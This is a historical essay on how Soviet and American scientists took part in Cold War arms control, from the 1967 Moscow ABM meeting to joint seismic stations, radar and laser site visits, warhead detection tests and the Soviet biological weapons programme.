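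Both witnesses belonged to the side trying to persuade him, so they may have mistaken his politeness for agreement. The American minutes of the December 1967 meeting, written at the time, do not fully fit their account.

### Moscow, December 1967

By 1967 the two governments were arguing directly about missile defence. In June, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, McNamara made the case against ABMs to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who rejected it. The United States then announced a thin ABM system of its own, intended mainly to defend against China. It had also proposed official talks and was waiting for a Soviet reply.

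That autumn Millionshchikov agreed to receive a group of American scientists to discuss ABMs. A covering note from the National Security Council (1967) called this "a sign of interest", but warned that it could be a "fishing expedition" ahead of official talks. The Americans met State Department and disarmament officials on 5 December to prepare. According to *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967), almost all the scientists thought the most useful result would be getting the Soviet side into official talks. Two days later Doty (1967) sent Millionshchikov some reading, a summary of the group's concerns and a list of questions.

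Several people at the meeting had close links to their governments. The American side included Wiesner, Ruina and Henry Kissinger, then a White House consultant. The Soviet side included Millionshchikov, Artsimovich and Kapitza, as well as Alexander Shchukin, a lieutenant general of engineering and deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons development. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* identifies some of the observers, who sat at the back and did not speak. They included the general who handled arms control for the General Staff, another senior official from the Military-Industrial Commission, a Foreign Ministry official and a KGB colonel. In practice this was a track 1.5 meeting, because officials from the parts of the Soviet state that built and planned nuclear weapons heard the Americans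 directly.

*U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' confidential minutes, shows the Americans explaining how their own side would react. Doty described a spiral in which each government makes cautious assumptions about the other's programmes and then overreacts. Shchukin asked whether the Americans were saying that Soviet ABMs had prompted the United States to build multiple-warhead missiles, and said he disagreed if so. George Rathjens, a weapons analyst, answered that they had. He allowed that the United States was perhaps overreacting, but it was building the missiles anyway.

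Wiesner had once suggested that each side could keep a minimum deterrent of 100 to 200 missiles. He now told the meeting that a defence would be extremely unsettling at that level. If each side had 200 warheads, a first strike that destroyed 80 per cent of the other side's would leave it with 40, and a defence able to stop 140 would stop them all. He thought ABMs might be a good thing only if both sides gave up offensive missiles completely, because the ABMs would then be insurance against a few hidden missiles.

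Shchukin was not persuaded. He repeated at length the official Soviet view that improving one's defences was perfectly moral. Anatoly Blagonravov, an aerospace engineer, said that everybody would welcome a perfect shield if one could exist. He conceded that defences might affect how many missiles the other side built, but expected both sides to go on making better ones regardless.

Millionshchikov recalled hearing Ruina's proposal in 1964. He said the Soviet scientists had not even thought it necessary to analyse it, because they assumed that nobody could ban defences without also dealing with offensive weapons. With memories of the Second World War so vivid, it was an idea "we could not put to our own public". He thought it was the Americans who had changed their position since then, and he was very satisfied that they would now discuss offence and defence together. Shchukin and Vladimir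 Khvostov, a historian who had advised the Foreign Ministry, also remarked on the change.

He did not sound as if he had accepted the American argument three years earlier, but he was speaking in front of the General Staff and the KGB and may have kept his real opinion to himself. He also said that it was too early to take the Americans' questions to the government, because if he recommended such things to a leader he would be examined like a student, and he did not want to be left without answers. The remark suggests that he expected a leader to listen to him, but had not yet raised these questions with one.

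However, the agenda that Millionshchikov proposed included ways to reduce ABM systems and keep them thin, and he confirmed to Wiesner that he wanted to discuss this. In 1964 his delegation had refused to consider the subject by itself. The two sides probably persuaded each other. The Soviet scientists came to treat limits on defences as a reasonable topic, while the Americans gave up trying to discuss defences alone.

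The meeting did much less to clarify what weapons each side had. Rathjens pleaded for more information about Soviet aims. He said the Americans could not tell whether the Tallinn line, a new Soviet defensive system, was meant to stop bombers, missiles or both, and that without an answer they would probably react as if it were both. The line was an anti-aircraft system, but the next two Soviet speakers turned to other matters. One of them, Kapitza, complained that American rocket bases surrounded his country, and several Americans told him there were no missiles on their foreign bases. This was not entirely true, since the US Army had Pershing missiles in West Germany.

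The minutes also record a poor forecast by Millionshchikov, who said he personally could not imagine an arms agreement while the United States was fighting in Vietnam in a way that could lead to a clash between the great powers. The two governments signed the treaty in May 1972, while the war was still going on. He may have meant what he said, or he may have hoped that the Americans would pass the message on to their government, but in either case Washington would have been wrong to rely on his forecast.

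### The case that the scientists moved Soviet policy

The Soviet government agreed to official talks in the summer of 1968, and they opened in November 1969. Evangelista argues that by then Soviet scientists had changed how their leaders thought about missile defence. He found that the scientists at Pugwash had personal or institutional ties to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, to Kosygin and to members of the commission that dealt with arms control. Some worked under senior academicians whom the leaders greatly respected. Soviet leaders also noticed when a prominent Soviet scientist and a military official disagreed at a conference in 1967 over whether to limit ABMs, which the scientist favoured. Soviet officials also began to use the strategic argument themselves, in public and in private talks with the Americans.

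The evidence does not include a record of a scientist making the case to a leader who then acted on it. Evangelista looked in the Soviet archives, but they held less than one might hope, according to notes of a conversation with him (*Matthew Evangelista, 1994*, Russian Peace and Democracy).

In September 1972, four months after the ABM Treaty was signed, Millionshchikov prepared a draft report for the leadership of the Soviet Academy. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, quotes it as saying that governments had examined several Pugwash proposals and used them in working out treaties. Millionshchikov listed the ABM Treaty as one of these. He thought the proposals reached governments because knowledgeable people talked at Pugwash and then unofficially informed the government bodies responsible for the problem.

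The report shows that a well-placed Soviet participant believed, or wanted his superiors to believe, that the meetings had mattered. But he ran the Soviet side of Pugwash and was summing up its first 15 years. His list also includes the partial test ban, where the evidence of Pugwash's influence is thin, and treaties on the seabed and biological weapons. At the December 1967 meeting, one of his colleagues, the geochemist Alexander Vinogradov, had complained that governments had not carried out a single Pugwash proposal.

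Kubbig makes the strongest claim for Doty's group. He treats it and Pugwash as an epistemic community, in Haas's sense of a network of experts to whom policymakers turn. He credits them with two historic achievements, persuading the Soviet Union to adopt the American scientists' approach to arms control and persuading its leaders to radically change their position on ABMs. He attributes this success to good timing, lasting networks and a deliberate search for common interests.

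Kubbig also calls the ABM discussions "trans-scientific", because they concerned whether defences were desirable and how the two countries wanted to live with each other, as well as whether the technology would work. This weakens the idea that scientists could settle such questions by checking each other's calculations. The Moscow minutes support his view. Blagonravov readily agreed that no existing defence was completely effective, but the participants disagreed about whether a government could decently promise not to protect its own people, which no calculation could resolve.

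### Other reasons to sign

Soviet leaders may have signed the treaty because their ABMs did not work. If their engineers had told them that the Moscow system could stop only a handful of missiles, they would have had little to lose from a ban on larger systems. The treaty's terms fit this explanation. It originally allowed each country two sites, one around its capital and one beside a field of long-range missiles. A 1974 protocol cut this to one each. As the National Security Archive describes, the Soviet Union could keep its Moscow site, while the United States kept one at Grand Forks, North Dakota, which Congress soon phased out. The Soviet government therefore gave up systems it might have built later but kept what it already had around Moscow.

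The scientists could still have contributed to this. In 1964 the Americans argued that ABMs would fail against a determined opponent and would set off an arms race. A Soviet adviser who rejected the second argument might have learned from the first, especially if he heard it from someone like Ruina, who had overseen American missile defence research. But Soviet engineers could also see for themselves how their system performed.

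Brezhnev and Kosygin also badly wanted an arms control agreement, to improve relations with the United States. Evangelista accepts that this mattered, and his 2023 lecture lists other pressures, including the cost of the arms race and the rough equality of the two nuclear forces. Wanting a treaty gave the Soviet leaders a reason to limit missile defences, which were easier to give up than missiles. But they might not have given them up if they had still believed that the defences could protect the country.

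Soviet leaders could also learn the strategic argument without the scientists. McNamara made it to Kosygin in person, and American negotiators repeated it once the official talks began. Anyone in Moscow who read English could find it in print, including in a long article on ABMs by the physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin in the March 1968 *Scientific American*. Evangelista himself found Soviet opponents of ABMs who had never attended Pugwash and had reached their view through their own reasoning and American writings. The scientists' contribution is also hard to separate from that of American officials. Doty told the Moscow meeting that his group's views were close to those of the administration, and the group had come from a briefing with people who worked for it. Soviet listeners may have valued the meeting partly as a way to learn what the administration thought.

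Soviet officials' use of the argument does not prove that they believed it, either. If they wanted a deal, they had reason to use terms the Americans already accepted. Nazarkin (2021), a former Soviet negotiator, points out that the two governments had exchanged positions by the 1980s, when the United States under Ronald Reagan was defending its missile defence programme and the Soviet Union was trying to stop it. Moscow may have learned the lesson of 1964 and kept to it, but in both periods the country that wanted limits was the one that feared the other's defences, as one would expect if neither had learned anything.

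The Americans also had bargaining power. By 1972 public and congressional opposition was threatening their ABM system, and in von Hippel's account Nixon had to trade it for limits on the Soviet one while the American system still had bargaining value. If the Soviet government expected American engineers to build the better defence, it would have had good reason to accept.

### How much credit the scientists deserve

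A 2022 assessment divided the case for these meetings into six claims and judged each against Evangelista's evidence. It found strong evidence that the meetings changed what participants wanted their governments to do. It found only weak evidence that participants would not have changed their minds without the meetings, that the meetings influenced Soviet leaders, or that they helped to produce a solution both sides could accept. It found no sign that the meetings generated new policy ideas, since the Americans arrived with theirs. The last claim was that the meetings helped the two sides share information and build relationships. The assessment found strong evidence that the scientists came to trust one another, but none that the governments used the meetings to exchange information about their ABM capabilities or intentions.

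The first of these verdicts seems generous, because it rests mainly on Millionshchikov's change of mind in 1964, which he did not acknowledge when he discussed that year in 1967. The finding on information is easier to accept, because Rathjens had to plead for information.

On whether the scientists made the difference, the assessment treated two possibilities as about equally likely. In one, all the technical advisers had given up on ABMs, and the leaders would have signed the treaty regardless of their views on strategic stability. In the other, some optimism about ABMs remained, and the scientists' warnings were crucial, although American officials might have supplied the same warnings. If there is a 50% chance that the scientists were indispensable in the second case, the overall chance that they made the difference is about one in four. That 50% is a guess, and someone who trusts Evangelista's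 judgement would put it higher.

The assessment concludes that if the scientists had any influence, it was because the leaders were already inclined to agree. This is better supported than its description of the treaty as a "big win" for unofficial diplomacy, since the treaty may well have happened without it. The scientists may have tipped a close decision, and they had a better chance of doing so because they had been making the argument for years before the leaders needed it.

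It is also unclear how much the treaty slowed the arms race. In *Talks about banning anti-ballistic missile systems*, Gell-Mann remembered it as sparing everyone extra expense and instability. It probably prevented some spending on defences, and it made later negotiations easier. But the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly. The United States also kept deploying the multiple-warhead missiles that Rathjens had described as a response to Soviet ABMs, even after the treaty limited those ABMs to a token force. The missiles may have had other purposes all along, or Ruina may have been right when he told the Moscow meeting that the arms race had a ratchet, which let it move forward but not back.

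### The paradox of state strength

Soviet scientists had fewer ways to influence policy than American ones. They could not campaign, publish freely or testify to a legislature, and the state decided which of them could go to Pugwash. But Evangelista (1995) argued in *The paradox of state strength* that a centralised state can be easier to influence. Outsiders have few ways to reach its leaders, who can close all of them, but leaders who are persuaded can act without first winning over a parliament, the press or rival agencies.

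A file from early 1960 shows how restricted access to the Soviet system was. On 5 January Joseph Rotblat wrote from London to the Soviet Academy to propose a Pugwash meeting on the test ban. The Academy's president then asked the Communist Party's Central Committee for permission to send a delegation, and on 23 February the request was item 16 on the party Secretariat's agenda. Within seven weeks, an invitation to a few scientists had gone almost to the top of the Soviet system, where officials could refuse it but had to consider it.

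American scientists had many more ways to be heard than Soviet scientists, but they also faced more competition. Wiesner and Ruina had both advised their government against ABMs, and Wiesner wrote an article in *Look*, a popular magazine, criticising the decision to deploy them. President Johnson went ahead anyway. According to von Hippel, Congress started listening to the technical critics only after the Army decided to put nuclear-armed interceptors in the suburbs of large cities and residents objected. In Moscow, a few respected academicians might have achieved as much through private conversation.

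Evangelista's best evidence for the paradox comes from the loosening of the Soviet system. In the 1980s supporters of disarmament had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and strategic defences. After 1989 they were freer to promote their ideas but less effective in getting the government to adopt them, because it had lost the power to impose decisions. Much else changed in those years, including the economy and eventually the country's borders, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the political structure.

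The paradox is also difficult to test on the ABM Treaty, which was signed eight years after the Udaipur paper. It fits well if the scientists spent most of that time trying to reach Brezhnev and he acted soon after they succeeded. If he had known the argument since Glassboro and signed only when his own missile defences had disappointed him, the paradox explains very little. The Soviet records that could show which happened have not come to light.

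## Joint measurements at Soviet and American weapons sites, 1983–1989

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a plan to develop the kind of nationwide missile defence that the ABM Treaty prohibited. Under his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, American engineers would look for ways to destroy Soviet missiles in flight, including lasers and other beam weapons in orbit. American physicists had spent the 1960s warning Soviet colleagues against missile defences, and the Soviet physicists now asked whether the Americans had changed their minds.

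The question came from the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat. Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, organised the committee after Reagan's speech. Roald Sagdeev, director of the Academy's Space Research Institute, was his deputy and later succeeded him as chairman. Two leaders of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Jeremy Stone and Frank von Hippel, replied that they wanted a stronger ABM Treaty. The two groups then began visiting each other to discuss arms control, as three of the participants recall in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026).

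Velikhov and Sagdeev already knew some senior American physicists through CISAC, the National Academy of Sciences' arms control committee. Its members included Richard Garwin, Wolfgang Panofsky and Charles Townes, who had all advised the US government on nuclear weapons. CISAC briefed American officials in private, while the FAS publicly opposed the administration's plans.

Velikhov also had unusual access to the Soviet leadership. In December 1984 the Central Committee sent him to Britain with Mikhail Gorbachev, and he became a close adviser to Gorbachev, who took power three months later.

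### The advice not to copy Star Wars

Sagdeev led several studies that advised the Soviet government to build cheap countermeasures instead of copying SDI. A defence in orbit works best if it hits missiles while their engines are still burning, before they release their warheads. The attacker can fit engines that burn out sooner, or spin the missile. Spinning spreads a laser's heat around the missile's circumference, so the laser needs roughly three times as much energy to burn through. The attacker can also add decoys or shoot down the satellites.

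The Soviet government eventually adopted this approach, but the timing weakens the case for crediting the scientists. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig reconstructed the decisions from papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official. Velikhov chaired an official review, which concluded that prototype beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Even so, in July 1985, four months after Gorbachev took power, the leadership approved a large research programme to match SDI, intended to provide the technical base for a multi-layered missile defence by 1995. Podvig suggests that the sceptical reports may even have helped the weapons industry make its case, because they recommended further research on beam weapons.

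The Soviet leadership turned to countermeasures only after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where Reagan refused to limit SDI. Two days later the Politburo asked the military and the weapons industry for plans, and it had detailed ones by July 1987. Most used proven technology, and some of the projects dated from 1984 or earlier. Podvig thinks these plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to negotiate cuts in their missiles without first stopping SDI.

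By then the leaders also had a diplomatic reason to stop imitating the Americans. The industry had rushed to prepare a test model of an orbiting laser weapon, Skif-DM. In February 1987 officials cancelled every experiment on it that might look like a weapons test, apparently because the Soviet Union was seeking a ban on such tests. The model failed to reach orbit that May, and by September work on its successor had stopped.

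The scientists had given good technical advice, and Velikhov could reach Gorbachev, but the government did not follow the advice for more than a year. Their work may have made the cheaper plan easier to accept. Podvig gives more weight to the arms talks, which offered the leadership an alternative to the weapons industry's proposals.

The scientists also helped to spread the fear that SDI could be used offensively. Their 1983 draft report warned that beam weapons in orbit could also attack targets on the ground as part of a first strike, and the published version had a chapter on this (Westwick 2008, *The strategic offense initiative?*). In June 1985 Gorbachev wrote to Reagan that the United States was really developing a new offensive weapon. Westwick argues that this fear kept Soviet opposition to SDI alive until 1989, whereas Podvig thinks Moscow effectively dropped the issue in 1987.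 They are partly describing different negotiations. In 1987 Gorbachev stopped demanding limits on SDI as a condition for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but he kept that condition for cuts in long-range missiles until 1989.

The State Department asked CISAC whether the fear was reasonable. In March 1986 Garwin, Townes and Richard Muller told officials that lasers in orbit could damage aircraft or blind people over large areas, but would be poor at starting fires and useless against missile silos. They added that nuclear weapons would do far more harm. The secretary of state, George Shultz, had suggested keeping SDI but negotiating limits on weapons that could strike the ground from space. The physicists saw no need for such limits, because the United States could credibly say it had no such purpose. At Reykjavik Reagan gave Gorbachev much the same answer.

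The physicists were probably right about the lasers. But Gorbachev had already written that governments judge a weapon by what it can do, whatever its owner says it is for, so an assurance about American intentions was unlikely to satisfy him. In this case, scientists on a committee set up to talk with the other side gave their own government a reason not to address one of that side's fears.

### How to muffle a nuclear explosion

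The scientists' best-known project concerned nuclear testing. Underground tests were still legal because of the early-1960s dispute over inspections. On 6 August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same. Reagan declined, citing doubts about verification.

American opponents of a test ban argued that the Soviet Union could hide tests in huge caverns. An ordinary underground test crushes the surrounding rock and sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavern, the pressure on the walls is too low to break the rock, so the walls flex and spring back, and much less energy escapes as seismic waves. The opponents said this could weaken the signal 300-fold. If the signal is proportional to the size of the explosion, a 30-kiloton test would then look like a 0.1-kiloton one. Von Hippel and colleagues call the claim exaggerated.

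Such a cavern would be very hard to dig in secret. The National Academies' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) includes a calculation for a 1-kiloton explosion in a salt cavity about 50 metres across, a kilometre underground. If the volume has to grow in proportion to the explosion, 30 kilotons would need a cavity more than 150 metres across, which would mean removing about two million cubic metres of salt. Even for a test of 1 to 5 kilotons, the National Academies listed many conditions that a country would have to meet to be confident of escaping detection.

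Seismologists could also detect small explosions more easily by recording faster vibrations than they normally used to study earthquakes. An explosion is over almost at once and starts from a small space, while a large earthquake tears along a fault for longer and produces mostly slow vibrations. On 14 September 1979, a group of instruments in Norway recorded a distant earthquake and a 0.5-kiloton Soviet test in Kazakhstan. The earthquake dominated the record between 1.2 and 3.2 vibrations a second, but the test stood out as a tall, narrow peak between 3.2 and 5.2. Fast vibrations fade sooner as they travel through rock, so the method works best with quiet stations fairly close to the explosion.

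These measurements could not rule out very small tests. *Seismic verification of underground explosions*, which sets out the sceptics' view, calls a verifiable ban on all tests "a contradiction in terms" because no instrument can give absolute assurance. That is true, but few arms agreements could meet that standard. The practical question is whether the tests a country could hide would be worth the risk of getting caught.

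People still argue about whether caverns are being used to muffle nuclear tests. According to IntelliNews' *US official confident China shook Kazakhstan with underground nuclear weapons test*, Yeaw, an American official, has said there is "virtually no doubt" that a magnitude-2.75 tremor was a Chinese test, and that China used a large cavity to muffle it. Von Hippel and colleagues, however, call the seismic evidence for Chinese tests ambiguous.

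### Three stations near Semipalatinsk

Several people thought of putting independent monitors near the test sites. Charles Archambeau, an American seismologist, designed clusters of stations for an international group of legislators. At a conference in Copenhagen in October 1985, Velikhov proposed a private laboratory to detect nuclear explosions. In May 1986, at a workshop in Moscow, the physicist Thomas Cochran suggested that his employer, an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), run stations jointly with the Soviet Academy. The stations would surround the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, and the American one in Nevada. Velikhov spent a weekend consulting colleagues and seeking government approval, then signed an agreement.

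The Soviet military strongly opposed the seismic monitoring. Kremlin papers published in *The Glasnost tours* (Hoffman, 2010) show that, to satisfy the military, the agreement required the scientists to switch off their monitors if Soviet testing resumed. The Central Committee also instructed its propaganda department to use the project for publicity, though the visiting scientists were doing real seismology.

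The American team arrived with its equipment on 9 July 1986. Within days it had placed about a dozen seismic devices in the hills of eastern Kazakhstan, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1986). The American and Soviet groups then built three stations around the test site, with permanent instruments in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from surface noise. Soviet seismologists made the return visit to Nevada two years later.

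The scientists measured background noise and set off chemical explosions near both sites to see how well the rock carried seismic waves. The stations could not record Soviet nuclear tests, because there were none until February 1987, and after that the instruments had to be switched off during each test.

That helped with another dispute. The United States had accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the 150-kiloton limit that a 1974 treaty set for underground tests. But seismic waves travel better through some rocks than others. If a signal from Kazakhstan reached distant instruments twice as strong as one from an equal explosion in Nevada, an analyst using the Nevada figures would mistake a legal 100-kiloton Soviet test for an illegal 200-kiloton one. In *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the seismic work, Amramina and Pilipenko say that correcting this error and showing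 that monitoring worked got the stalled negotiations moving.

The project did less to answer the argument about caverns. A government would be unlikely to cheat at the one site foreign scientists had ringed with seismometers. Detecting cheating elsewhere would take a nationwide network, and three stations could only suggest that such a network was possible. They did show that the Soviet government would let Americans put instruments near its most secret sites, which few people in Washington would have expected when Khrushchev was complaining about spies.

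### From the House vote to the end of testing

Von Hippel and colleagues write that Soviet openness had a "dramatic impact" in the US House of Representatives. Christopher Paine, a congressional aide who had attended a Moscow workshop, worked with Representative Edward Markey on a measure to stop American tests above 1 kiloton as long as the Soviet Union did the same. Markey showed the House the first seismogram from Kazakhstan. The measure passed in August 1986, according to the 2026 account, though von Hippel said July in a 2025 talk.

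It is hard to tell how many votes the seismogram changed. The instruments had been in Kazakhstan for only about a month, and a mass movement against the arms race had been pressuring Congress for years. In June 1982, about a million people gathered in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons. Von Hippel thinks politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. The stations probably helped existing supporters answer the verification objection more than they won new support.

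The joint measurements did not persuade the Reagan administration or the Senate. In September 1990 the Senate did unanimously approve two agreements from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions, after negotiators had worked out detailed arrangements for verifying compliance. But van der Vink and Paine report that President George H. W. Bush's administration said it would need an undefined period of implementation before considering further limits. Better verification did not lead straight to a ban, which suggests that doubts about verification had never been the only objection.

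Congress forced a halt to American testing in 1992, when Bush signed a law that also required negotiations on a complete ban. Those negotiations produced the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996. The treaty has never entered into force, partly because the United States has not ratified it, but von Hippel and colleagues say that every nuclear-armed country except North Korea has complied with it since 1998. The seismic project helped the campaign for a ban at an early stage, but the law came six years after the House vote, when the Cold War had ended and the Soviet Union had dissolved.

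### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American satellites detected a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed radars for early warning of missile attack only along the edge of a country, facing outward. This one was deep inside the Soviet Union and faced across Soviet territory. The rule existed because large radars take years to build, so a new one in the interior could be the first sign of a forbidden nationwide missile defence.

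The Reagan administration said that the radar broke the treaty and might be meant for "battle management", or guiding interceptors towards incoming warheads. The Soviet government said it tracked satellites. American intelligence analysts had a better explanation, judging in one declassified CIA report that the radar was for early warning. In another, written in June 1986 and kept secret until 2000, they concluded that it was meant to close a gap in the warning network, and that the Soviet Union had chosen the site because it was cheaper and close to transport. However, Gordon (1986), in *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'*, reported that analysts disagreed about how suitable such radars were for missile defence.

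In September 1987 Velikhov took three members of Congress, several of their aides, journalists and two American scientists, Cochran and Archambeau, to see the radar. They spent four hours there, took about 1,000 photographs and brought home samples of the concrete. They found shoddy construction and no protection against nuclear blasts. They also looked at the spacing of the receiver elements. A radar of this type steers its beam by combining signals from many fixed elements. These normally sit about half a wavelength apart, so their spacing shows roughly what wavelength the radar uses. The wavelength was too long for battle management, which requires more precise tracking.

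The visitors were right about that, but they announced that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say* (1987). They also repeated their hosts' claim that the radar tracked satellites. Soviet officials already knew that the radar contradicted the treaty, as Katayev (1986) had written in an internal note nine months earlier. Two years after the visit, Cochran described it more accurately as a violation but no threat.

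The State Department said the visit had not changed its view and suggested that the trip might be propaganda. Congress did not change its position either. The House had voted 416 to 0 that May that the radar was a violation, and a week after the visitors returned, the Senate repeated its demand that the Soviet Union dismantle it, according to a statement from the Reagan Library (1987). The visitors' evidence did not settle the debate in Washington over whether the radar was meant for battle management. In July 1988 Powell sent Reagan a letter in which twenty senators still argued that this was its likely purpose (*Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*). They pointed to the radar's high power and its position near missile bases, which gave the Soviet Union at least six minutes less warning.

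The visit may have had more effect in Moscow. In October 1987 Gorbachev told Shultz that construction of the radar would stop for a year. But the ministers responsible for arms control still wanted American concessions in return for giving it up. The foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation only in 1989, and the government then began to demolish the radar. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this, because in November 1987 Shevardnadze had signed a memo on how to bargain over the radar.

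American pressure is at least as good an explanation for the demolition. Powell's papers said there should be no treaty on long-range missiles until the Soviet Union had resolved the violation, and Gorbachev badly wanted that treaty. The visit did show that the Soviet government would let foreigners inspect a site it had been lying about, though it kept up the lie during the tour.

### The lasers at Sary Shagan

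The Soviet Union ended its main programme of lasers for missile defence in 1978, after they failed to perform well enough. In its 1985 booklet *Soviet Military Power*, the Pentagon nevertheless said that the Soviet Union had two ground-based lasers able to attack satellites. The booklet included an artist's drawing of a domed building at the Sary Shagan test range in Kazakhstan, firing a white beam into the sky.

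To correct the mistake, Velikhov proposed in February 1987 that Gorbachev invite Americans to the range. Central Committee officials objected that visitors would quickly see how old the equipment was, and rejected the idea within a week. Soviet leaders knew the American claim was wrong and was helping Reagan justify SDI, but they were too embarrassed to disprove it.

He finally took a group there on 8 July 1989. Von Hippel, who was among them, found lasers about as powerful as those sold to factories in the West, and a computer made of transistor boards wired together. The operators said they had tried to bounce a beam off a satellite fitted with a special reflector but had never detected the reflection. The visitors concluded that the lasers could not damage a satellite.

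The Pentagon stood by its estimate. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Laser Facility Seen As No Threat* described the Pentagon as plainly embarrassed, but quoted a spokesman as saying that the Defense Intelligence Agency "remains very comfortable" with the assessment. The Pentagon had some grounds for caution. The Soviet scientists acknowledged that the site had begun as a weapons project, and they refused to discuss their laser research elsewhere or open it to visitors. A visit to one site cannot prove that there is nothing at another, which was also the difficulty with the missile gap. Still, the Pentagon was defending a specific claim about Sary Shagan, where scientists had now seen the equipment.

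The scientists could settle this question about secret capabilities, at least for one site, because their hosts let them inspect it. They could not have settled it at a conference. The Soviet government could have corrected the error two years earlier if it had been willing to look weak.

### A warhead on the Black Sea

Hundreds of American cruise missiles on ships and submarines could reach Moscow from the waters around Europe. The Soviet government wanted limits on the nuclear-armed ones. American negotiators refused, saying that nobody could tell a nuclear cruise missile from a conventional one without an unacceptably close inspection. Sagdeev wanted to find out how far away instruments could detect a warhead.

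With Gorbachev's support, Velikhov borrowed the missile cruiser *Slava* for one day, 5 July 1989. The ship was off Yalta with a single nuclear-armed cruise missile in one of its launchers. The crew had rehearsed for weeks because Soviet officials worried that the Americans would learn too much about the warhead's design.

Warheads contain a little plutonium-240, which constantly gives off neutrons as some of its atoms split by themselves. A Soviet helicopter with a neutron detector strapped to its side detected these neutrons from 70 metres away. Because neutrons spread out as they travel, the detector receives only about a fiftieth as many at that distance as at ten metres, even before the air absorbs any. Cochran and Steve Fetter, a physicist at the University of Maryland, also used an American instrument on board the ship to measure the warhead's gamma rays, which reveal what materials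 it contains. Soviet physicists later disclosed that they had already flown the helicopter system over American ships carrying nuclear weapons.

The experiment disproved the broad claim that warheads could not be detected from a distance, but it did not show that a treaty could rely on such detection. Cochran said that the range was longer than predicted because of a peculiarity in how the Soviet Union made its warheads, so American ones might be harder to detect. A navy could also hide a warhead behind shielding, and seawater absorbs neutrons well, so submarines are especially hard to check. Neutrons detected by the helicopter meant that a warhead was probably on board, but a failure to detect any did not rule one out. The Los Angeles Times thought the result unlikely to persuade the US government to let Soviet inspectors near its ships.

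Velikhov also took the group to a closed city in the Urals to show that the Soviet Union was beginning to shut down the reactors there that made plutonium for weapons. Von Hippel and colleagues trace a 1994 agreement to end such production back to this visit. But the United States had already closed its own reactors for safety reasons, so neither side had much production left to give up.

### Taking warheads apart

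The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles required both countries to destroy the missiles but not their warheads. A Reagan administration official explained to the Senate that checking the destruction of warheads would be too intrusive. In 1987, von Hippel and Sagdeev had set up a joint study group to find less intrusive methods. The group published its proposals in a 1990 book, *Reversing the Arms Race*.

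Congress then ordered the Department of Energy to do its own study. The department did not dispute the method, but it doubted there was much point in verifying the destruction of some warheads when nobody knew how many the Soviet Union had. This objection was reasonable, because if a country might have 30,000 or 40,000 warheads, watching it destroy 5,000 leaves its rival unsure whether 25,000 or 35,000 remain.

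Fetter had worked on a partial answer, later called nuclear archaeology. All Soviet plutonium, and most American plutonium, came from reactors with graphite cores. The neutrons that make plutonium in a reactor's fuel also change trace elements in the graphite, and those changes add up over the reactor's life. Inspectors can measure them to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has made in total, then compare the estimate with the government's declaration. An American government laboratory tested the technique and found it accurate, but no arms control agreement has used it.

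A less technical idea had a much larger effect. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, an MIT physicist who had written about the uranium market, approached Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy. Neff suggested diluting the uranium from surplus warheads and selling it as fuel for power stations. Mikhailov liked the idea, and Neff publicised it in *The New York Times*. It helped that an almost bankrupt government could afford the plan and that Mikhailov was about to become the minister in charge. Under the deal that followed, Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium, from roughly 20,000 warheads. Between 1993 and 2013 the diluted uranium supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear power stations and earned Russia about $17 billion.

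## The academies' talks on biological weapons, 1985–1989

CISAC's talks with the Soviet Academy about biological weapons grew out of a discussion in Moscow in June 1985. They depended much more on trust than the visits to Sary Shagan and the *Slava*, where Americans could examine the equipment for themselves. In the talks, the Americans mostly had to judge what their Soviet colleagues told them, and they believed a false account of the incident that had raised the most suspicion in Washington.

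The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons but allows defensive research. The Soviet Union signed it while secretly starting the largest germ weapons programme any country has ever had.

### Weapons work in civilian institutes

Five of the programme's laboratories belonged to the Ministry of Defence. According to *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, nearly 50 other institutes and factories worked under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the health and agriculture ministries, and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation. Kenneth Alibek, a former deputy director for science at Biopreparat, put the total workforce at about 70,000. By 1987 Biopreparat could have made 200 kilograms of dried anthrax or plague bacteria a week if the government had ordered it.

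The institute that hosted the talks had close ties to the Soviet biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) draws on interviews with former weapons scientists, most of whom credited the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov with persuading the leadership to start the programme around 1970. Several thought he cared little about weapons and wanted power and money to hand out within Soviet science. By 1986 he directed the Shemyakin Institute of Bioorganic Chemistry in Moscow, where the two delegations met. A later director, who called the work "biosecurity", said the institute was one of five Academy institutes chosen to carry out the decrees Ovchinnikov had won from the government.

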